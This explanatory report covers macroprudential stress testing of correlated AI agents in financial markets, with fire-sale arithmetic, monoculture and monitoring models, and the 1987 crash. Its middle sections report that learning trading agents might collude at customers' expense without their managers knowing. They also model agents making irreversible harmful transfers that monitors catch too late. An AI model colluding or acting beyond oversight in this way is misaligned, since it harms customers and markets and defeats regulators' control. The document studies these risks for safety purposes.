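# Macroprudential stress tests for correlated AI agents in financial markets

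## What a macroprudential stress test is and why similar AI agents matter to it

A stress test estimates what a severe but plausible shock would do to a firm or to a whole financial system. Most tests that bank regulators run are microprudential, meaning they assess the soundness of one firm at a time. A macroprudential stress test assesses the stability of the system, so it also counts the losses that firms inflict on one another when they all react to the same shock.

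AI gives regulators a new reason to care about those reactions. Banks, funds and their customers have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders or approving loans, with little or no human approval of each one. Many firms may build their agents on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI products. If the agents are similar, they may sell assets, refuse credit or withdraw deposits at the same time, and a small shock could grow into a large one.

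### How an ordinary bank stress test runs

The Federal Reserve tests the largest US banks every year, starting with a scenario for a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized in February, unemployment rises to 10%, and house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.

Models then project how each of 32 banks would fare under those numbers over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects total losses of $708 billion. Loans account for $625 billion, including $203 billion from credit cards, the largest single category, while trading losses and the failure of trading partners cost only $37 billion. The banks would earn about $719 billion after expenses but before these losses, so they would roughly break even over the full period.

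The last step is to calculate how much capital each bank has left. Capital is the money that belongs to a bank's owners rather than its depositors and lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which divides the highest-quality capital by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For the 32 banks together, the ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recovers to 12.7%. The regulatory minimum is 4.5%. Individual banks' lowest ratios range from 6.7% at First Citizens to 32.2% at Charles Schwab. The Federal Reserve compares each bank's capital with that bank's own losses.

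British tests follow the same plan. Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) describes a scenario with house prices down 28%, unemployment at 8.5% and the Bank of England's interest rate at 8%. In that scenario, the big lenders' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11%, and none of them needed to raise more capital.

### Why firms that pass alone can fail together

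The Federal Reserve fixes the 58% fall in share prices before the calculation begins. In a real market, banks that responded by selling shares would push prices lower still, but the test does not include this effect for any of the 32 banks.

Price impact is the change in price that a trade of a given size causes. Suppose selling £100 million of a bond lowers its price by 1%. A fund that sells £20 million then lowers the price by about 0.2%, which hardly anyone would notice.

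Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets. A fund with £20 million of its own and £80 million of borrowed money can hold £100 million of the bond, five times its own money. If the price falls by 5%, the fund loses £5 million, a quarter of its own money.

A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces further selling. If the fund's lenders limit its holdings to five times its own money, and it has £15 million of that money left after the fall, it can hold only £75 million of bonds and must sell £20 million. Ten identical funds would together sell £200 million, lowering the price another 2%, and the new losses would force them to sell about £60 million more. With thirty funds, the first round of selling alone would lower the price by 6%, more than the initial shock, even though each fund would have passed a test that assumed a 5% fall.

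Lending can also reinforce itself, though more slowly. Economists call behaviour procyclical when it amplifies the rises and falls of markets or credit. A lender that advances up to 80% of a home's value will offer £240,000 on a £300,000 house. If the value falls to £270,000, the lender will offer only £216,000, so buyers can bid less and prices fall again.

Investors acting alike can destabilise markets without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that banks and other investors who cut risk simultaneously could set off fire sales and make borrowing more expensive for households and companies. A mild case followed within a year. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), selling by hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to pursue similar strategies in several government bond markets contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs.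 Little of the disturbance reached other markets, so similar positions and high leverage do not always lead to a crisis.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for spotting risks to the UK financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), it noted that a system can be fragile even when every firm in it manages its own risks well, because firms often lack the information or incentive to allow for their effects on others. The committee worried that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would make fire sales worse. It saw a similar danger in lending. If many banks relied on the same flawed model component, they could all misprice the same loans, take losses together and then cut back credit, much as shared misjudgements of risk helped to cause the 2008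 crisis.

The committee also said AI might help, because better use of data could leave fewer leveraged firms exposed to a sudden price move, and more customised investment products could make investors' holdings less alike. It did not say which effect would be stronger. Autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use, so the committee reasoned from how markets work rather than from any record of AI agents causing trouble.

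### What the agents do

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the decades-long history of automation in finance into three overlapping generations. Early algorithms followed explicit rules, such as splitting a large order into small pieces over an afternoon. Machine-learning systems then added predictions, such as a share's return or a borrower's chance of default, but people generally decided how to use them. AI agents, the third generation, gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out within any limits the firm has set.

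A trading agent might read prices, company filings and news, forecast how a bond will perform, choose how much to buy or sell, check the trade against the firm's risk limits and send the order. When the Bank of England spoke to specialist trading firms for its 2025 paper, most of their AI was still part of rule-based systems with a person involved. Firms were experimenting with more autonomous models, but these need a lot of good data and can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data. Both problems make stress tests harder to design, because there are few past examples of severe market stress.

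A lending agent would take an application, check the documents, estimate the risk of default, set an interest rate and approve or refuse the loan. Some British lenders were already using AI for separate parts of this, including screening, scoring and pricing, but the Bank judged that the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall.

Cash-moving agents can shift money between accounts for households or companies. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) foresaw tools that would instantly reallocate a household's deposits across banks according to criteria the customer sets, such as the interest rate or the apparent safety of the bank. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists routine jobs in a company's treasury department, including sweeping up idle balances, monitoring collateral and responding to margin calls, which are demands from a lender or broker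 for more cash or collateral.

The newsletter Fintech Takes illustrates how an AI agent differs from a fixed rule. An instruction to move $500 into a current account whenever the balance drops below $100 needs no interpretation, but the result of an instruction to maximise interest income depends on the model that interprets it. Thousands of customers with their own fixed thresholds would move money on different days, whereas thousands who gave one popular agent the same open-ended goal might all leave a bank on the afternoon it cut its rate. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee thinks widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each system does what its owner intended.

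Most financial agents have narrow powers for now, but those powers seem likely to grow. In *The Mills Review*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and expects consumers to have their own agents soon.

### Herding, common response, collusion and supplier failure

Discussions of AI and financial stability often run together several problems that have little in common except that many machines are involved.

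Synchronisation means that many agents take the same action at nearly the same time, whatever the cause. It is herding when the agents copy each other. For example, one agent sells a bank's bonds, and a second detects the sale, treats it as a sign of bad news and sells too. In a common response, the agents react alike to the same information without copying each other. If a central bank announces a surprise rate rise, a hundred agents that process the announcement in the same way all sell within a second. Hiding the agents' trades from one another would stop herding but not a common response. The two are hard to tell apart in live markets, because a falling price is a public signal that also reflects what other traders have just done. An experimenter can separate them by controlling what each agent sees.

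Officials do not always distinguish a common response from herding. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility. That is a common response, but Breeden then described the Bank's related research as a study of herding.

Collusion is a separate problem, in which agents sustain joint profits at their customers' expense, for instance by each keeping a wide gap between its buying and selling prices. The Bank noted in its 2025 paper that learning models might collude without their human managers intending or knowing it. Prices in a colluding market may be calm, so a test that looks for crashes could miss the collusion. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan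 Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, names collusion alongside amplified volatility and threats to liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much).

The failure of a shared supplier can stop many firms at once without any of their agents making a decision. If a large model provider went offline, banks that depended on it might be unable to make urgent payments. The Bank gives the example of the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Backup suppliers would help in such an outage, but they would do little if a hundred working agents all tried to sell.

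### Similar views and simultaneous actions

Even agents that respond alike may trade at different times. For example, the agents at three funds might all conclude that a government bond is overpriced. One sells within seconds. Another sends its proposal to a manager, who approves it the next morning. The third fund's rules prevent its agent from selling until the end of the month, so the sales are spread over weeks.

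Agents with different views can also sell at the same time. One agent might hold a bond because it expects interest rates to fall, while another holds the same bond as protection against a drop in shares. If both firms have a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts a portfolio's exposure when volatility or losses pass a limit, a jump in volatility could make both agents sell in the same minute.

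Gong builds this difference into a simple model. Each agent produces a recommendation, and the firm's approval rules, limits and checks turn it into an executed action, *q*. Gong then measures synchronisation as the average correlation between the executed actions of every pair of participants:

ρ = [2 / *N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ corr(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

*N* is the number of participants. A value of 1 would mean that they all move in step, and a value near 0 would mean no common pattern on average. The formula excludes the recommendations because only executed trades move prices. Gong offers the model as a way to organise the problem and has not fitted it to market data. A regulator using the measure would also have to choose a time window, since orders that look unrelated from one second to the next may line up over a day.

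Regulators therefore need two sorts of test. To find out whether agents hold similar views, a tester can give them all the same information and compare their recommendations. To find out whether they would act together, the tester also needs to know the approval rules, the limits, the amounts borrowed and the speed of execution. The remedies also differ. A wider variety of models could make views more diverse, but it would not stop two firms with the same volatility limit from acting together, whereas different limits or staggered timing might.

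### How agents come to act alike

There are several routes to similar behaviour, and one pair of agents may share more than one of them:

- The same foundation model. Products from different vendors can look unrelated to their buyers and still inherit one model's way of interpreting events, including its mistakes.
- The same data. Agents that learned from one historical data set may draw the same lessons from it and have the same gaps.
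- The same training goals. If developers reward agents for beating the same index or avoiding the same kind of loss, the agents may settle on similar strategies.
- The same risk rules. Many firms limit value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed only on a stated small share of days. When markets turn volatile, VaR rises for all of them and they may have to cut positions together.
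- The same news feed. One headline, true or false, reaches every subscriber's agent at once.
- The same prompts, meaning the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. Firms that keep a vendor's default wording give their agents the same brief.

The Bank of England's 2025 paper adds that firms across the market may converge on very similar model designs. A regulator who only counted suppliers would miss this.

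However, AI agents that have much in common do not always behave alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of AI that had the same goals in the same environment. Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models, the type of AI behind most current agents, were less prone to runs, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

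The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November the Bank added that recent incidents had further shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and the interactions among many of them.

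## Theory: when similar decisions add up and feed on themselves

There is little evidence about AI agents in real markets, but theory can show how much a given degree of similarity would matter. Much of the argument rests on calculating how much the average decision of many agents swings when their errors are correlated, and how far a price falls in total when each fall triggers more selling.

### How correlated errors add up

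Suppose *N* AI agents each decide how much of a share to buy or sell, and each order is too large or too small by some error. The errors have variance σ², which measures how widely they spread around zero, and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add the *N* individual variances to the *N*(*N* − 1) terms for pairs of agents, each worth ρσ², and divide by *N*²:

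Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join, because individual errors cancel out. The second term, ρσ², stays the same however many agents there are. Ross, So and colleagues call this second term a risk floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

Independent agents would have an average error with variance σ²/*N*. Setting that expression equal to the actual variance gives the effective number of decision-makers, which is how many independent agents would produce the same variation:

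*N*(effective) = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.4, 1,000 agents count as 1,000 / 400.6, or about 2.5, independent agents. The variance of their average order is about 400 times what it would be under independence, so the standard deviation is about 20 times as large. If the average order of 1,000 independent agents typically missed by £1,000, the average order of these agents would typically miss by about £20,000. Adding more agents hardly helps, because ten agents with the same correlation already count as 2.2 and a million count as 2.5.

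Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies the formula to AI agents that manage savings for individual clients, and breaks the correlation into its sources:

ρ = (1 − *h*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Of the rest, *c* is the share common to all foundation models. *H* measures concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli takes *H* = 0.66 from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and *c* = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' measurements, and assumes *h* = 0.4. The effective number is then about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even with countless small providers it would only reach 3.5, because the models would still have much in common. The result depends heavily on the assumed value of *h*. If client circumstances accounted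 for 80% of the variation, the effective number would be about 6.

A low effective number can sometimes help the market. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, agents will close the gap faster if they all buy it. Ross and colleagues therefore split each agent's action into a part that pushes the price towards its true value and a remainder, and apply the floor only to the remainder. Correlation in the remainder does damage when the agents' shared reasoning or information is wrong. A regulator who knew only that agents often traded together could not tell whether they were correcting prices or distorting them.

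### Rare losses from a shared model

Variance combines ordinary swings and extreme losses in one measure, but financial regulators worry most about extreme losses. Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument to these losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026). They work at the Federal Reserve but present the analysis as their own views.

In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One is specific to the agent, and the other comes from a shock that hits every agent on the same foundation model, such as a faulty update. They measure risk by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5% of periods.

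In their example, the individual losses average 0.15 units. The shared shock adds 1 unit and occurs in 3% of periods, so the average loss is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. With many agents, the individual losses average out, and the bad periods are those in which the shock occurs. These make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, about four times the average loss. Adding more agents does not reduce it. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall of a large group would fall to 0.15, the same as its average loss.

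### How a price fall feeds on itself

Neither calculation so far includes any reaction to falling prices. The loop gain, κ, is the further price fall caused, through the selling it triggers, by each unit of price fall. An initial fall *s* leads to a second fall of κ*s*, a third of κ²*s* and so on. If κ is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

Total fall = *s* + κ*s* + κ²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − κ)

Suppose agents run £100bn on one rule, which sells 10% of their holdings after a 2% fall and proportionally more or less after other falls, and that every £10bn of sales lowers the price by 1%. A 2% shock triggers £10bn of sales, which lower the price by another 1%. That triggers £5bn of sales and a further 0.5% fall, and so on. Each fall causes another half as large, a loop gain of 0.5, so the 2% shock becomes a 4% fall and the agents sell £20bn in total. If only half the money followed the rule,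 the gain would be 0.25 and the total fall about 2.7%.

If the other £50bn followed the opposite rule, buying at the same rate when prices fell, the gain would be zero and the price would fall by only the original 2%. A market can therefore contain many agents with identical rules and remain stable if enough money trades in the opposite direction.

The multiplier rises steeply as the gain κ approaches 1. It is 5 at a gain of 0.8 and 20 at 0.95, so a small error in estimating the gain can cause a large error in the predicted crash. Kohli notes that ignoring the drop in the value of the holdings themselves overstates the gain. A fund that wants to cut a £100m holding to £90m after a 2% price fall needs to sell only £8m, because the fall has already removed £2m.

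The gain may also change during a crash. In the earlier example of thirty leveraged funds, a 5% fall forced sales that lowered the price another 6%, a gain of 1.2. The next round would lower it about 5.4%, a gain of 0.9, because the funds would have fewer bonds left to sell. Value-at-risk limits and other rules that don't explicitly require selling can create the same loop.

### Why large sales move prices less per pound

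The worked example assumed that every £10bn of sales has the same effect. Kohli instead uses the square-root law, a common approximation in which price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold. If selling £10bn lowers the price by 1%, it takes £40bn of sales to lower it by 2%. Each extra pound of sales lowers the price by less than the one before.

The table repeats the example under both assumptions, with a 2% shock and the same selling rule.

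| Money on the rule | Loop gain with constant impact | Total fall with constant impact | Total fall with square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50bn | 0.25 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| £100bn | 0.50 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| £150bn | 0.75 | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| £200bn | 1.00 | No limit until the agents run out of assets | 4.0% |

Constant impact produces a tipping point at £200bn, but square-root impact produces none, because the loop gain falls as sales accumulate. Small sales do slightly more harm under square-root impact than under constant impact, which is why the £50bn row shows a larger fall.

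The flattening curve keeps a cascade from growing without limit, but the fall can still be large. In Kohli's model, price impact also rises with volatility. If volatility doubled, so that £10bn of sales moved the price by 2%, the same shock with £100bn following the rule would produce a fall of about 5.2% instead of 3.3%. A test that used price impact measured in a quiet month would underestimate the fall.

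Kohli combines the two calculations in an approximate formula for severe falls. Correlation among the agents' trades determines the size of their combined order, and the loop gain determines how much further the price falls. Quadrupling the correlation doubles the typical combined order, which moves the price about 41% more under the square-root law. Raising the loop gain from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the fall 50% larger. Under these assumptions, the automatic selling rules could matter as much as the similarity of the agents' opinions.

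### Running because others may run

Agents can set off a cascade without a fixed selling rule, because they may sell when they expect others to. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models investors who must decide whether to run or stay during a time of stress. Their choices are strategic complements, meaning that running becomes more attractive to each investor as more of the others run.

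A small difference in how likely investors think a run is can change whether they stay or leave. Suppose an investor earns £5 by staying if the others stay, loses £20 by staying if they run, and pays £1 to leave early. Staying is the better choice only if the chance of a run is below 24%. An investor who puts the chance at 20% stays and one who puts it at 25% leaves, even if both think the bank or fund is sound.

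Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI affects this decision through better information processing, common data and speed. If a thousand investors make their own estimates, some estimates will cross the 24% line before others, so withdrawals may be gradual. If their AI agents use the same data and analysis, the estimates may cross the line together. Fast execution then leaves little time for a buyer or a central bank to step in.

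In the model, investors switch from staying to running at a threshold proportional to (1 − μ)*p* + μ, where μ is the share of investors who use AI and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that applies to the rest. If *p* were 0.5, going from no AI investors to half would raise the expression from 0.5 to 0.75, so the threshold would rise by half and investors would run in a wider range of conditions. More precise information would not change the threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer but crises faster and more severe, mainly by worsening familiar weaknesses such as leverage, scarce liquidity and opacity.

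The prediction depends on agents responding to incentives as the theory assumes. Anand and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will, since the language models they tested were less prone to runs than algorithms that learned by trial and error. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, the chance of a crisis also depends on how effective the authorities are, so a higher threshold need not lead to a crisis.

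### Agents that defer to one another

Herding creates another feedback loop. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent adds to its own behaviour a fraction λ of the average behaviour of its peers. This multiplies the group's average by 1/(1 − λ), by the same algebra as for falling prices. With λ = 0.5, the expected shortfall of 0.75 in their earlier example would double to 1.5.

However, constant deference only magnifies a shared shock that already exists. In a very large group with no such shock, individual errors cancel out, leaving nothing for the multiplier to magnify. The average loss rises, but the group has no unusually bad periods.

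The result changes if agents defer more when markets are under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's second example, λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The group's average loss is about 0.17 in normal periods and 0.375 under stress, and its expected shortfall is 0.29. The agents share no model, prompt or tool, and no common shock affects their losses directly, so running every agent on a different foundation model would not remove the problem.

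The same stress still makes all the agents in this example more deferential at once. Nagaraj and Lee show that splitting the agents into separate groups would help if each group faced independent stress, though the benefit grows slowly as groups are added. The excess of the expected shortfall over the average loss falls from 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. A market-wide panic would hit all the groups together and remove much of that benefit. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture because no experiment had tested it when they wrote. If λ turned out to be the same in calm and stressed markets, this source of risk would disappear.

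### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

When each firm picks the model that is best for itself, the firms can end up worse off as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for firms that screen job or loan applicants. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

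If two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator would reassess the remaining candidates and might find a good one that the algorithm had ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that even when the algorithm is accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, the two firms can make worse hires in total than if both had used their own evaluators.

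The proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than the evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other does better with an independent evaluator. That advantage shrinks as the algorithm improves, until at some level of accuracy the other firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, the firms' total result when both use the algorithm equals what a firm gets by choosing first with an evaluator plus what a firm gets by choosing second with an evaluator after its rival has used the algorithm. If both used evaluators, the first firm to choose would do just as well, and the second would have better candidates left because its rival chose less accurately, so the total would be higher. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but the total is still lower than if both used evaluators.

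The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either ranking must be better, on average, than that ranking's second choice. Second, a firm must be better off when the rival that chooses before it is less accurate. These conditions hold in several standard models but not all. In one common ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate independent one.

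Some known losses are also small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one case with two firms. In another case, with three firms, each firm's average benefit is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. A much more accurate algorithm can make the firms better off despite the lack of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market, but leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of shared algorithms.

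The result means that a shared credit model could lower the quality of banks' loans even in a year with no recession to expose the problem. It also shows why regulators cannot assume that competition will produce enough variety, since each firm ignores the harm its choice does to the others. It is not a model of a market crash, however.

### Can monitoring replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model when the harm is irreversible, as with a large transfer that nobody can recall. In their example, a shared shock again strikes in 3% of periods. It raises the chance that an agent takes a harmful action of this kind from 1% to 50%, and each such action causes a loss of 1 unit. The expected shortfall is then 0.304 per agent, however many agents there are.

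Taking away the agents' power to make the transfer, or reducing the share of agents exposed to the shock, would lower the figure towards 0.01. Monitoring leaves it at 0.304 because the model assumes that monitors respond only after the transfer has gone through. Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption, and the conclusion follows almost directly from it. A bank could stop the harm by requiring staff to approve each large transfer before the money left, but the model rules that out. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, a hard limit checked before each order counts as prevention. The useful distinction for a regulator is therefore whether a control acts before or after the order goes through.

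A fire sale only partly fits the assumption of irreversibility. Each completed sale may be final, but stopping the cascade early can prevent later ones. In the £100bn example with constant price impact, a halt after the first round would limit the fall to 3% instead of 4%, if the remaining sellers did not return as soon as the halt ended.

Nagaraj and Lee show that monitoring can work on reversible harms if it is fast enough. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing is drifting towards its limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second would detect the problem and respond in about 3.6 seconds on average, but one that checks every 30 seconds would be too late. Adding monitors helps only up to a point, because the variance floor also applies to their errors. If five monitors read the same faulty price feed, all five may miss the same problem.

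Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from markets. If the shared shock struck in 0.3% of periods instead of 3%, the irreversible part of the example would give an expected shortfall of about 0.04 instead of 0.304. Monitoring would still not reduce it, but a regulator might reasonably decide that a ban on useful transfers would do more harm than good. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that history may contain one such event or none, which leaves almost no data for estimating the probability.

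They nevertheless recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model in advance. That would reduce the damage from a fault in one model, but it would not stop agents on different models from deferring to each other or following the same selling rule. In Kohli's simulations, spreading clients across more providers barely changed market-wide selling, because automatic risk rules caused most of it.

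## Market crashes involving shared trading rules: 1987, 2007 and 2010

No crash so far has involved large numbers of AI agents, but groups of traders have followed similar automatic rules before. Portfolio insurers did so in October 1987, and quantitative hedge funds probably did in August 2007. In May 2010, a single automatic program sold into a market where many of the middlemen were high-speed trading firms. Researchers still disagree about how much of the damage the rules caused.

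### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance let pension funds and other large investors gain from a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. It imitated a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. The fund used a computer model, rather than an actual option, to decide how much to sell as prices fell and buy back as they rose. Abken's *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance* distinguishes the strategy from other hedges by this continuous adjustment. Most insurers traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares.

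Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and the market falls 10%, leaving it with $90 million. According to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), a typical model called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio after such a fall. The fund sells $20 million of futures, a position that gains when the market falls. If the market drops another 10%, the shares lose $9 million but the futures make $2 million, so the fund loses $7 million. It then sells more futures, so it loses even less in the next drop.

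If the market instead returns to its starting level after the first fall, the shares are worth $100 million again, but the fund loses about $2.2 million on the futures because it sold low and must buy back high. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written for Stories.Finance by someone who worked on the Brady report, explains that these losses were supposed to total less than the price of a put option.

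The hedge works only if somebody buys the futures at close to the last price. A fund that can't trade until the market has already dropped 20% gets no protection from that drop. One fund could usually count on finding a buyer, but by October 1987 portfolio insurers were managing $60–90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. If a 10% fall required each fund to sell futures worth 20% of its portfolio, they would have to sell $12–18 billion in total. The funds would respond alike because they all reacted to the same index.

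### From 14 to 20 October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October 1987, when the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected and members of Congress filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, the shares of takeover candidates collapsed and the Dow Jones index lost 95 points. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $530 million of shares that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

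By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. Under their models, insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the volume excluding market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell all day). Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares. The task force stressed how few firms were involved. Three insurers made $2.8 billion of the futures sales, and one sold $1.7 billion across the two markets. Another institution sold shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each, then stopped at about 2 p.m.

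Futures traded in Chicago and shares in New York. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so they passed the selling pressure from Chicago to New York. That afternoon, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system led many of them to stop. Without these important buyers, futures fell far below share prices, and the gap deterred people who might have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading. In *The Crash of 1987*, a participant's account, Bookstaber (2017) blames feedback selling combined with the difference in speed between the two markets.

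On Tuesday, futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading. The halt stopped most portfolio insurers from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour, until companies' plans to buy back their own shares helped prices recover. The timing suggests that insurers' selling was driving prices. However, the halt also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares, so it doesn't isolate the insurers' effect. Exchanges later adopted formal trading halts.

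### Was the selling large enough?

Portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October 1987 came to only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, asked how the sale of one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. Many economists assumed that selling 1% of all shares would lower prices by no more than 1%. On that assumption, the insurers' sales from 15 to 20 October would have lowered prices by at most 0.63%.

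Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) argue in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that this greatly underestimates price impact. They start from about 400,000 orders that large US investors placed between 2001 and 2005 when moving portfolios of shares. To apply the results to the whole market, they assume that time effectively passes faster in busier markets. In their example, one day in index futures is equivalent to 225 days in a typical share. Selling 5% of a day's futures volume is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days.

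Their formula predicts that the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales would cause a fall of about 17%, roughly half the actual fall of 32%. Kyle had worked on the Brady report, so the study is not an independent check on the report. The table compares the formula with four other episodes, using both price-impact assumptions from the theory above.

| Episode | Actual fall | Predicted with constant impact | Predicted with square-root impact |
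|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales by investors with borrowed money, October 1929 | 25% | 46% | 3.9% |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 32% | 17% | 1.3% |
| One investor's futures sale, 22 October 1987 | 22% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Sale of a rogue trader's positions, January 2008 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.7% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Constant impact fits the 1987 and 2008 falls much better than square-root impact does, but it greatly overestimates the 1929 fall and explains little of the 2010 one. Data from ordinary trading do not settle which assumption is right. Kyle and Obizhaeva report that square-root impact fits orders in individual shares somewhat better overall, while constant impact fits the very largest orders in the busiest shares slightly better. A stress test using the same sales could therefore produce a fall of either 1% or 17%, depending on which assumption its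 designer chooses.

The loop gain before the crash depends on the same choice. In July 1987, Leland told Congress that a 100-point fall in the Dow, then about 4%, might require portfolio insurers to sell $4 billion. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that, under constant impact, these sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4%, putting the loop gain just under the tipping point of 1. Months before the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, had published a study that described such a cascade but dismissed the risk as remote.

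### The case against blaming portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurers sold in the United States, but share prices collapsed around the world. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell more than 20% that month. Measured in local currency, the US fall was the fifth smallest. Several Asian markets began to plunge on 19 October before New York opened. Countries with computer-directed trading had smaller falls on average, but most such market characteristics were no longer statistically significant when Roll considered several together. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market usually moved with the world index.

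Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that heavy selling in one country can lower prices in others because investors trade across borders. US portfolio insurers had been selling since 14 October, so they could have contributed to the falls in Asia even though Asian markets fell before New York on the 19th. With only 23 markets, all closely linked, it is hard to tell whether the shock spread from New York or hit every country directly. Still, Roll's comparison is strong evidence that a market could fall by 20% without portfolio insurers of its own.

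The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), also doubted the cascade theory. It concluded that feedback between futures and shares could explain at most a limited, short-term adjustment between their prices, and that a broader fall in valuations caused this adjustment.

*Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey of investors conducted right after the 1987 crash. Only 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% of institutions and 10.1% of wealthy individuals had some kind of stop-loss policy, a plan to sell after losses. Shiller suggests that some funds with formal insurance would have sold in a falling market anyway. About a third of individuals and half of institutions had also been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before this one, which may have made them quicker to see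 a bad week as the start of another crash.

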